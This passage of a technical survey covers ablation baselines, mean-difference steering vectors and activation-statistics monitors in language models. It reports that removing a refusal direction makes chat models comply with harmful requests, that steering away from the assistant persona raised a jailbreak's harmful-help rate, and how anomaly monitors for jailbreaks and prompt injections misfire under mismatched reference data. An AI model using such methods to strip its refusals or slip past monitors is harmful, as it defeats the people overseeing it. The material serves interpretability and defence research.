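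The example shows that a set of prompts does not determine a single correct circuit. Whether working out a token's position is part of the task is up to the researcher, who decides it by choosing an ablation, even without considering the question.

### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

The athlete example shows two ways an ablation can do damage, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers need. Spoofing inserts information that either leads later layers to treat the prompt as a different one, or conflicts with the remaining components' outputs and produces a state that never occurred in training.

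They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, a sensible model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead carries the value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss measures how much the component's information is worth.

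Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least harm. A short proof shows that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a smaller gap. Suppose a method draws its value a at random without regard to the prompt. Zero and mean ablation fit this description, since their draws always give the same value, and so does resampling. Because the draw is independent of the prompt, the method's overall gap is the average of gap(a) over the draws. The optimal constant a* has the smallest gap of any constant by definition, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value that could enter it:

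overall gap = average of gap(a) ≥ gap(a*)

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with a constant, which carries no information about the prompt, so deletion is already complete. Li and Janson conclude that any excess over gap(a*) comes from spoofing. Their proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement value depends on the prompt and may carry useful information about it.

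"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" measures how much loss increases when each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small is ablated on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the increase under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. The paper attributes about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation, and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation, to spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later parts of the model. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

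### What the optimal constant takes from the task

The optimal constant has no formula, so Li and Janson search for it. They start from the component's mean over 20,000 task prompts and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the gap on the task dataset. The resulting constant is fitted even more closely to the task than the mean is. The proof guarantees the smallest gap only for the dataset used to compute the gap, and another dataset would generally have a different optimum.

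The fitted constant can also supply whatever the task's prompts have in common. For example, if every prompt in a dataset had the answer "Paris", the search could find a constant that makes the model output "Paris", and the gap would be close to zero even for a component that normally retrieves the answer. Optimal ablation is therefore best at measuring information that varies between the task's prompts. Like mean ablation, it can miss a component that contributes the same thing to every prompt.

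The choice of ablation also changes how good the hand-traced circuits look. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson's search found smaller indirect-object circuits with gaps 84–85% below that of the original circuit. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower. They count this in favour of optimal ablation because people who had studied the model closely chose the original components. The evidence is suggestive, but Wang and colleagues used their own ablations to help choose those components.

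Li and Janson acknowledge that a tuned constant might activate a mechanism that the intact model does not rely on. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. However, GPT-2 has spare mechanisms for the much simpler indirect-object task.

### Backup heads and four replacement rules

Three attention heads, called name movers, are largely responsible for writing the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three reduces the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads identified in earlier work then contribute more and make up most of the loss. A small drop after ablation may therefore mean that other components have taken over the ablated component's role, and a better replacement value would not reveal this.

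Their method finds backups by measuring each head's effect twice:

score of head u = (effect of ablating u after removing the name movers) − (effect of ablating u in the intact model)

A backup head scores high because it has little effect at first and a large one later, while an irrelevant head has little effect both times. Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads by this score and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking.

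| Replacement value | Ranking by a single ablation | Ranking by the difference between two ablations |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random values with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The difference between the two measurements varies much less with the replacement value than the single ablation does, plausibly because subtraction removes some of the harm that a poor replacement causes in both. Gong and colleagues also used the same random draw for a head both times, so chance differences between draws don't affect its score.

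The ranking was stable across different rules for turning reference data into a replacement value, but the experiment did not vary the reference data itself. The mean, resample and random values all came from the same 96 indirect-object prompts, so a mean computed from web pages or chats could still change the ranking.

### Benchmarks use a replacement value too

Picard and colleagues found that rankings of attribution methods depend on how the test replaces deleted pixels. Circuit benchmarks have the same problem. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fix the altered prompt for every test case because they think it largely defines the task. For example, if the altered prompt swaps a name for a random one, the circuit has to choose the indirect object over a random name rather than simply produce the indirect object.

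They searched for circuits with mean, counterfactual and optimal ablation, using the same gradient-based search method each time. They then scored all the circuits with counterfactual ablation, measuring how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's across a range of circuit sizes. A score of 0 means the two match, and random circuits scored about 0.7.

| Test | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
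|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Multiple-choice questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Model with a known circuit (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Circuits found with counterfactual ablation did best in the first three rows, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected this because the search used the same kind of ablation as the test. The last row avoids this problem because they trained a small model to carry out a known circuit, so they could check directly whether each search ranked the true connections above the others. Counterfactual ablation came last of the three there, although the differences are small and come from a single model. The large advantage on GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that counterfactual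 ablation finds more accurate circuits.

The comparison also does not fully test optimal ablation, because Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants beforehand to save computation, whereas Li and Janson adjust them together with the circuit.

### Averages over pretraining data

Most of these experiments take replacement values from the task's own prompts or altered copies of them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) uses the pretraining data instead. The researchers trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that performs well when every other unit is frozen at its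 mean over the pretraining data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

Using the pretraining mean makes the circuit account for more of the task. Every prompt in the quotation-mark task contains an open string, so a mean over those prompts would keep any signal that a string is open. Most positions in the pretraining data are not inside an open string, so the pretraining mean largely removes that signal and the circuit has to supply it. The pretraining mean still keeps whatever is common to Python code in general.

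Gao and colleagues give an example of what activation patching can miss. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair differ only in how the variable is initialized, and each pair uses its own variable name. Patching from one prompt to its partner leaves the name unchanged, so the units that carry the name never appear to matter. In early experiments, patching made good scores easier to reach, but the circuits were unsatisfying for this reason. The same effect hid the positional connection in the compiled model.

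Gao and colleagues also defend mean ablation against causal scrubbing, a stricter standard under which a unit outside the circuit must be replaceable by any value it takes on the pretraining data, not just by its average. In early tests, this standard was much harder for their circuits to meet. They argue that mean ablation is still informative because an unnatural average can do harm only if the circuit depends on that unit, and the harm should usually make the circuit look worse rather than better.

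Both standards have merit. Suppose two units outside the circuit always cancel, with one at +5 when the other is at −5. Freezing both at their mean of zero changes nothing. Drawing each unit's value from a different document breaks the cancellation, and the circuit fails because of a disturbance that never occurs in the intact model. But if nothing cancels a unit's variation, the circuit has to work despite that variation in normal operation, and freezing the unit removes this difficulty from the test.

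As their main safeguard, Gao and colleagues ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running, which severely damages performance. This confirms that the model needs the circuit, but not that the circuit would work if the other units varied as they normally do. They accept that full confidence would require some version of causal scrubbing.

### From templates to ordinary text

Gao and colleagues checked parts of their circuits outside the handmade tasks. Some units in the quotation-mark circuit kept the same meaning across the whole pretraining distribution, but others did not. One signal in that circuit appeared to be constant on the task prompts, and treating it as constant also worked well across all the pretraining data. Doing so raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, less than a fifth of the increase from a zero ablation in the same test.

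Gao and colleagues tested a circuit for closing brackets in a different way, by using it to predict the full model's errors. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and that stray brackets in a comment would inflate it. Both kinds of input caused mistakes in the full model, and the long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation was derived from short templates but correctly predicted behaviour on inputs unlike them.

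This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from small models of Python code. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues goes a little further with language. Its hidden test set for indirect objects uses a familiar kind of sentence with names and objects that are absent from the public data. The benchmark also includes real school science questions, but these involve finding new circuits on the new task. Neither part tests whether a circuit found on templates still accounts for the model's behaviour in a conversation.

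Such a test is difficult partly because of the replacement values. Counterfactual ablation works best when the two prompts match token by token. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and the same sentence with "not" added. The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so the patch replaces the activation for "in" with the one for "city" and inserts conflicting information throughout the rest of the sentence. Two ordinary chat messages would rarely match even this well.

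Averages for each token position have a related problem when prompts differ in length. In Li and Janson's indirect-object data, only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the average there would be that prompt's own activation, and ablating with it would change nothing. They avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. In chats that range from five tokens to five thousand, doing the same would pool almost all positions, and the average would mix user messages, replies and template markers.

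In their circuit experiments, Li and Janson used a single optimal constant at every position after the first, which removes the need for matching prompts. They propose this as a way to study a model on samples of its training text, but they ran these experiments on the indirect-object prompts and on one template about the years events begin and end.

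## Contrast sets behind mean-difference steering vectors

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations, instead of removing or replacing them as ablation does, to make the model more polite, for example, or more likely to refuse. The vector is usually a mean-difference vector, which is the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour minus the average on prompts that don't. The second set of prompts is the reference distribution, and it affects the vector as much as the first set does.

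### What the subtraction removes

To build a mean-difference vector, a researcher chooses a positive and a negative set of prompts, a layer and a token position, such as the last token before the model's reply. The researcher runs the model on every prompt, saves the activation h at that layer and position, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average of h over the positive prompts − average of h over the negative prompts

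To steer the model, software adds αv to its activations as it generates text, where α sets the strength. Software can also monitor the model by measuring the projection of its activations onto v, without changing them.

Random differences between prompts average out as the sets grow, and anything equally common in both sets cancels. Every other difference between the sets stays in the vector v, even if it is unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes the behaviour, the second encodes the format of the text, and the positive prompts average (4, 3). If the negative prompts have the same format and average (1, 3), then v is (3, 0). If they have a different format and average (1, 0), then v is (3, 3), and format accounts for half of its squared length.

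A monitor that uses the vector (3, 3) cannot distinguish the format from the behaviour. An activation at (1, 3) has the format without the behaviour, and one at (4, 0) has the behaviour without the format, but both have a dot product of 12 with (3, 3). With (3, 0), the dot products are 3 and 12.

### Four kinds of reference

Contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues described in 2023, uses matched answers to multiple-choice questions. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. To build a vector for short-sightedness, the researcher runs the model on the question twice, once followed by the letter of the impatient answer and once by the letter of the patient one. The text before the letter is identical, so its topic and format cancel. The letters cancel only if the impatient answer is A as often as B.

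The refusal direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding it makes chat models refuse harmless requests, while removing it makes them comply with harmful ones. The two sets of instructions differ in topic, wording and whether the model detects harm, as well as in whether it refuses. Detecting harm is separate from refusing, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite recent work that found distinct directions for the two.

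Mean-centring uses general text as the reference, which helps when a concept has no obvious opposite. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Ole Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 200 stories in each of three genres and averaged GPT-2 XL's activations on them. They then subtracted the average over 200 short web texts like those GPT-2 was trained on. Before the subtraction, the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous", matched all three genre vectors best. Afterwards, the best matches included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports. In another experiment, they used the method to make GPT-J perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Centring raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer, but did not help at every layer. The gain may not carry over to other models,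 since *Steering off Course*, a study of up to 36 models, found that the effectiveness of such task vectors varied substantially.

Subtracting the web-text average appears to have made the genre vectors point away from web pages as well as towards a genre. In an early layer, the words that matched the centred fantasy vector least included "Reply", "Advertisement" and "News", and those for science fiction included "Reuters". Subtracting the average over all three genres instead would have cancelled whatever the stories had in common.

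In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed emotion vectors for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the mean across emotions as the reference. They had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. Because every emotion had the same topics, the subtraction largely removes the effect of topic. It also largely removes anything that all the emotional stories share, so the "calm" vector compares calm with an average emotion rather than with no emotion.

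They then ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the directions in which its activations varied most. From every emotion vector, they removed the top directions that together accounted for half the variance in the neutral activations. In the earlier example, if neutral text varied mainly along the second coordinate, this step would turn (3, 3) into (3, 0). It would also remove any part of an emotion that lay along that coordinate, and it would not remove a difference in format that never varied within the neutral text. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the step reduced fluctuations from token to token, but that their qualitative findings held without it.

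| Reference | What mostly cancels | What can remain besides the concept |
|---|---|---|
| The same question with the opposite answer | The question, its topic and its format | The answer letter, if one letter is more often positive |
| Harmless instructions | The chat format | Topic, wording and the detection of harm |
| General web text | Features common to most text | The style of the target texts, and the absence of web-page features |
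| Stories about other emotions | Story format, shared topics and emotion in general | Words and situations typical of one emotion |

The emotion vectors came from stories, but they also responded to chat. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 user messages that implied an emotion without naming it, and measured the vectors' responses just before the assistant's reply. The vector for the implied emotion generally responded most. Responses also changed when the researchers altered only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol, which a difference in format could not explain. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its preference for that activity by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. Adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

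All 12 messages activated the "loving" vector. The researchers consider this consistent with the assistant's tendency to respond with empathy, but a constant difference between story text and the marker that opens the assistant's turn could produce the same pattern. Readings from emotionally neutral chats would help to separate the two explanations.

### Shifting an activation or setting its value

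Adding αv moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it starts. Directional ablation, the usual way of removing a behaviour, instead sets the projection onto v to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that zero is an arbitrary target, because typical activations are often far from the origin and a model's normal level of a behaviour is rarely none. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and their affine method stores a reference point as well as a direction:

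new h = h − proj(h) + proj(m) + αv

Here proj(h) is the part of h that lies along v, and m is the average activation on the negative prompts. Setting α to 0 gives every activation the average projection of the negative set, and setting it to 1 gives the average projection of the positive set.

Suppose harmless requests average 20 along v and harmful ones average 23. If a new activation is at 22, adding v moves it to 25. The affine method sets it to 20 or 23, depending on α. Directional ablation sets it to 0, a move more than seven times the gap between the two averages.

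This may explain a failure that Marshall and colleagues found in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model. Directional ablation made the model produce gibberish, while the affine method produced a coherent answer to the same harmful request. On Llama 3 8B, one of ten models they tested, the refusal rate still depended on the prompt when they added v. With the affine method, the model refused harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate for a given α. The control was imperfect, since it worked best with α at −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1.

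The affine method relies on the negative prompts for both the direction and the reference point. If a new system prompt raises every activation by 5 along v, the difference between the two averages stays the same, so adding v has the same effect on the projection as before. But the affine method with α = 0 still sets activations to 20, although harmless requests now average 25. That is useful if the rise reflects the unwanted behaviour, but it distorts normal activations if the rise reflects only a change of format.

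### Why some vectors steer unreliably

In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of steering vectors on individual prompts. They found that a vector's effect varied greatly from one input to the next, even on data like that used to build it. Part of the cause was a bias towards particular answer tokens and positions, which simple changes to the data did not fix. Vectors often still worked after the prompt changed, but for several concepts reasonable changes made them fail. Vectors also tended to generalise less well when they pushed a model towards something it didn't normally do, which Tan and colleagues point out is often the purpose of steering.

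Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigates the causes of this unreliability. Its main findings first appeared in a workshop paper by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun built contrastive vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat from 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's personality and attitudes, using 250 pairs for each vector. Braun then tested each vector on 500 new questions, measuring whether it raised the score of the answer showing the behaviour relative to the other answer. The relative score rose on average, but it fell in about a third of all cases, and in 3% to 50% of cases depending on the dataset.

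For most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500, so too little data was not the main problem. The averages were stable, but some of them described the individual pairs badly.

Two measurements on the training activations predicted how well a vector would steer. One is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. If two pairs give differences of (3, 4) and (3, −4), each is 5 long, but their average is (3, 0), which is only 3 long and has a cosine of 0.6 with each of them. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were typically about twice as long as their average. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, because more of their content cancelled. The other measurement is how well v separates the positive and negative activations:

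separation = distance between the two averages along v ÷ typical spread within each set

Both measurements correlated significantly with steering success across the 36 datasets. Neither requires steering the model, so a researcher can use them to screen vectors beforehand. Braun notes that the evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one question format.

Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. Each type used a different combination of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86, but no prompt type was clearly better than the others, and the vectors from each type moved 29–43% of answers the wrong way. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one prompt type were usually hard to steer with the others.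 Braun concludes that the difficulty comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, which better prompts cannot fix.

Two vectors with the same average success can succeed on different questions, since the effects of some prompt types were negatively correlated across questions. The comparison may also have favoured one prompt type, because the test questions had the same format as its training prompts.

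Another problem with the cosine measurement is that vectors from prompts with instructions did not steer better, even though their training pairs agreed more closely. When Braun left the answers blank in these prompts, 10 pairs were enough to reach a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most datasets. The repeated instructions probably add the same component to every difference, which raises the agreement without improving the representation of the behaviour. High agreement may therefore be a good sign when researchers compare behaviours using one prompt type, but not when they compare prompt types.

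### Different vectors with similar effects

Two very different vectors can steer a model in the same way if the later layers ignore the part in which they differ. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a proof. Let J be the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output score changes when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly. For weak steering:

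change in output scores ≈ αJv

If Ju = 0 for some nonzero vector u, then J(v + u) = Jv, so v and v + u have the same effect. The same holds for any multiple of u, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. For example, if the output depends only on the first coordinate, then (3, 0) and (3, 3) steer identically. Measuring the model's behaviour therefore cannot show which of the equivalent vectors represents the concept.

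The proof assumes that the model's functions are smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the trait, and that steering can affect the output at all. It also assumes that the same direction u has no effect on the output for any prompt. Otherwise v and v + u would not match on every prompt, because J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath support this last assumption by showing that Llama-3.1-8B's activations varied noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But a push in a direction where activations barely vary may still change the output, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether these directions are the ones that have no effect.

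The experiments covered five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector v and used classifiers to score the trait in the model's replies. The average change (the difference in means divided by the spread) was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen2.5-3B, below 0.2, the usual cut-off for a negligible effect. In a separate test, however, the change reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.

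The output scores also differed substantially. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as v shifted the next-token scores by 41 to 118 units, depending on the trait, while steering itself had shifted them by 44 to 113. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the scores more. The change from adding the perpendicular vector was 0.67–0.73 times as large as the change from the random replacement in Qwen, and 0.47–0.68 times as large in Llama. The Qwen ratios are close to the 0.71 expected from a model equally sensitive to every direction. Adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the activation by L, while swapping v for a random vector, which is almost always nearly perpendicular to v, moves it by about 1.41L. The experiments show that different vectors can produce similar trait scores, but not that they produce the same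 output.

Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern for refusal. They built 11 refusal directions for each of three chat models, each from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. The reasons for refusing ranged from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Most directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, so the differences between them came from the refusal prompts. Typical cosine similarities between directions were 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Even so, they could rebuild each direction quite closely from a few sparse autoencoder latents, and the directions shared many of these latents.

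Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma-2-9B made it refuse at least 92% of the prompts that called for a refusal and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. One led it to stress that it isn't human, and another to raise moral objections. This is good evidence that changing the vector need not change whether a model refuses, but when steering is strong enough to make the model refuse nearly everything, differences in refusal rate have little room to appear. The rates did differ on Qwen-7B, where the direction for incomplete requests produced refusals on only about half of the prompts, compared with more than 90% for the others.

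The choice of positive prompts matters much more for removing refusal than for inducing it. In Qwen, removing a direction built from a single category stopped between 0.9% and 73.5% of the model's refusals of harmful prompts, while removing one built from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 87.1%. The mixture was also far more effective than any single category in the other two models.

Two vectors with similar steering effects can give different scores when used in a monitor. If the later layers ignore the second coordinate, (3, 0) and (3, 3) steer alike. But a monitor takes the dot product of the vector with the activation itself, so the second coordinate still affects the score. For the activation (1, 3), the dot product is 3 with (3, 0) and 12 with (3, 3).

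### System prompts, languages and long conversations

Researchers use the same averaging method to study a model's character. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which capture traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Christina Lu and colleagues introduced the Assistant Axis in 2026. It is the average activation when a model answers as its usual assistant character minus the average when it plays other characters.

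Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built a separate axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. They asked the same 50 questions with translated system prompts for 30 roles, and again with no system prompt to obtain the default assistant. The two sets of prompts therefore differ both in whether the model is asked to play a role and in whether there is a system message. Part of the axis may reflect the presence of a system message, much as (3, 3) partly reflects format. Giving the default assistant a neutral system message of similar length would reduce this difference.

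The axes varied between languages. Their cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two English runs had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili runs 0.886, so sampling noise explains little of the gap. Similarity was generally higher for languages with more pages on the web. The result also held for a persona vector built from only five contrasting roles, although its similarities were higher. Unchecked machine translation could have contributed to the differences, as could the AI judge that selected fully role-played replies. The judge accepted 82% of replies in the best-resourced languages and 38% in the least-resourced, but the trend persisted when Yoo and colleagues used every reply.

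These differences had only a small effect on steering. The researchers combined a role-playing jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. The model gave clearly useful help 51.1% of the time without steering and 22.9% with strong steering towards the assistant. When they steered away from the assistant, a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. When they steered towards the assistant, the effects of the two axes differed significantly at only one steering strength.

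A threshold set in English transferred much worse. Lu and colleagues had proposed a safeguard called activation capping, which raises any projection below a fixed minimum up to it. With the English axis and minimum, the average default state was above the minimum in English but below it in all 30 other languages. The safeguard would therefore alter ordinary assistant behaviour in those languages, most of all in those with the least web text. Yoo and colleagues suggest calibrating the minimum separately for each language.

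Other behaviours may transfer better or worse than the assistant persona. Yoo and colleagues cite one study that found refusal directions were nearly parallel across 14 languages, and another that found the English refusal signal was only weakly preserved in four African languages.

Long conversations pose a different problem because the model keeps reading text it wrote while being steered. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a test of 20-turn chats with Qwen3-8B, using steering settings chosen on the opening turn. With contrastive activation addition, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got stuck in repetitive loops. The share fell from 91% to 71% when the system prompt asked for the concept instead, and from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method, which also uses the covariance of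 the activations.

A steering vector can keep pushing activations in the intended direction while the text deteriorates. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that steering Llama-3.3-70B at a fixed strength kept the replies' projections high from turn to turn. With steering against a dismissive persona, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. It stayed below 5% with steering against a dishonest persona.

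## Activation means and covariances

A mean-difference vector records only the gap between two averages, but many other tools store an average itself, often with a measure of spread, and use these statistics to process every new activation. Anomaly detectors use them to judge which inputs are unusual. Some methods for erasing a concept or correcting a fact use them to limit the damage to everything else the model represents. The statistics depend on the text used to compute them, which might be Wikipedia articles or a few hundred clean prompts.

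### Centring, standardizing and whitening

A developer who has estimated a mean μ, a standard deviation σᵢ for each coordinate and a covariance matrix Σ can rescale an activation h in three ways.

| Operation | Formula | Effect on the reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | h − μ | Every coordinate averages zero |
| Standardizing | (hᵢ − μᵢ) ÷ σᵢ for each coordinate i | Every coordinate also has a variance of 1 |
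| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ) | The coordinates are also uncorrelated |

The length of the whitened vector is the Mahalanobis distance, the covariance-based distance introduced earlier. The standardized vector has the same length if the coordinates are uncorrelated, but not otherwise. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A deviation of (1, 1) fits this pattern and has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0, while (1, −1) goes against it and has a distance of about 4.5. With standardization alone, both deviations have a length of about 1.4.

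Dividing by the spread gives the most weight to coordinates that barely vary in the reference data. If a coordinate has a variance of 0.01 on web text, its standard deviation is 0.1, and a deviation of 1 has a distance of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. If its variance on chat is 1, the same deviation has a distance of only 1. A monitor that stores the web-text variance can therefore flag an ordinary chat message as a severe anomaly.

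Small mismatches also add up across coordinates. With 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, the squared distance of a reference example averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. If every variance is just 10% higher on chats, their squared distance averages about 4,506, or 4.5 standard deviations higher. A threshold that only 1% of reference examples exceed would flag about 98% of chats. Real activations are less regular, and the effect would be smaller if distances in the reference data varied more.

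### Anomaly detectors

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) built a monitor that relies on this sensitivity, because they found the clearest signs of misbehaviour in coordinates that hardly vary on clean prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the monitor takes the change in activation from each layer to the next, standardizes it with statistics from 200 clean examples and measures its length. It combines the lengths from all layers into one score and blocks the reply if the score is too high. On four chat models, it flagged 92–100% of jailbreaks that used a well-known role-play template.

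Min and colleagues assume that the clean examples come from the expected deployment distribution. For the jailbreak tests, they used general instruction-following examples. For prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model has to process, they estimated the statistics separately for each task from clean samples. When the task was answering emails, the monitor detected every injection of malicious code on all four models. When the task was answering questions about code, it detected between 43% and 100% of them, depending on the model. Malicious code differs more from reference emails than from reference code. For the same reason, a legitimate email containing code might raise a false alarm.

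Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on questions harder than those in the reference data. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They computed the Mahalanobis detector's mean and covariance from correctly answered questions in the easiest quarter, then tested it on the hardest quarter with new names. Its AUROC averaged 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is chance.

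Results varied widely by subject. The average across all detectors on Llama was at least 0.89 for each kind of arithmetic but 0.49 for questions about city populations. By accident, the answer to the population questions was almost always "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set. This shift cannot fully explain the low average, because the detectors on Mistral averaged 0.909 on the same questions.

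A detector that also used the covariance of the unlabelled hard questions did better, averaging 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This is close to a test of re-estimating the statistics on deployment data, but the unlabelled questions included the anomalies, which may have improved the detector's results. The problem in the worked example can also go undetected when performance is measured by AUROC. If every distance doubled on hard questions, for normal and anomalous cases alike, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold set on easy questions could flag nearly every case.

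*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) stores one average for safe prompts, another for unsafe prompts and a shared covariance, all computed from the training set of an existing safety filter. It labels a prompt as out of distribution if it is far from both averages, which means only that the prompt is unfamiliar. This is more accurate than calling it dangerous, because a harmless request in a new format can be far from both averages and a harmful request in a familiar form can be close to one of them.

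### A robot monitor with stored normalization

Developers often standardize activations before training a probe, and then have to store the means and spreads along with the probe's weights. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, did this for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Their probe scores how close the robot is to failing:

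score = sigmoid(w · (h − m)/s + b)

Here m and s contain each coordinate's mean and standard deviation in the fitting data, and the sigmoid maps the result to between 0 and 1. Mahato and Ren fitted the probe on simulated episodes in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. Its AUROC was 0.972 on failed episodes of this kind, but 0.689 on those in which the image was shifted instead. The first figure overstates the probe's performance because the fitting and test episodes shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed. The probe also averaged 3.32 warnings per episode on clean images, even though Mahato and Ren had set the threshold on those same episodes.

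An outdated m cannot explain the lower AUROC, because changing the mean in a linear score preserves the ranking. An outdated s could explain it, because s affects the relative weight of the coordinates. The learned weights w could also explain it. Mahato and Ren applied the probe to the shifted images without refitting any part of it, so their results don't separate the effects of s and w.

### Too few samples

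A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. If a developer estimates it from 1,000 samples, its rank is at most 999, because the deviations from the sample mean span no more than 999 directions. The estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,097 other directions. It is also zero for a coordinate that responds only to chat markers if the reference data has none.

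The developer has to regularize the matrix, which means altering it to avoid dividing by zero. Common remedies give very different distances.

| Remedy | Distance of a deviation of 1 in a missed direction |
|---|---|
| Drop the missed directions | 0 |
| Add 1 to every variance | 1 |
| Add 0.01 to every variance | 10 |
| Add 0.0001 to every variance | 100 |

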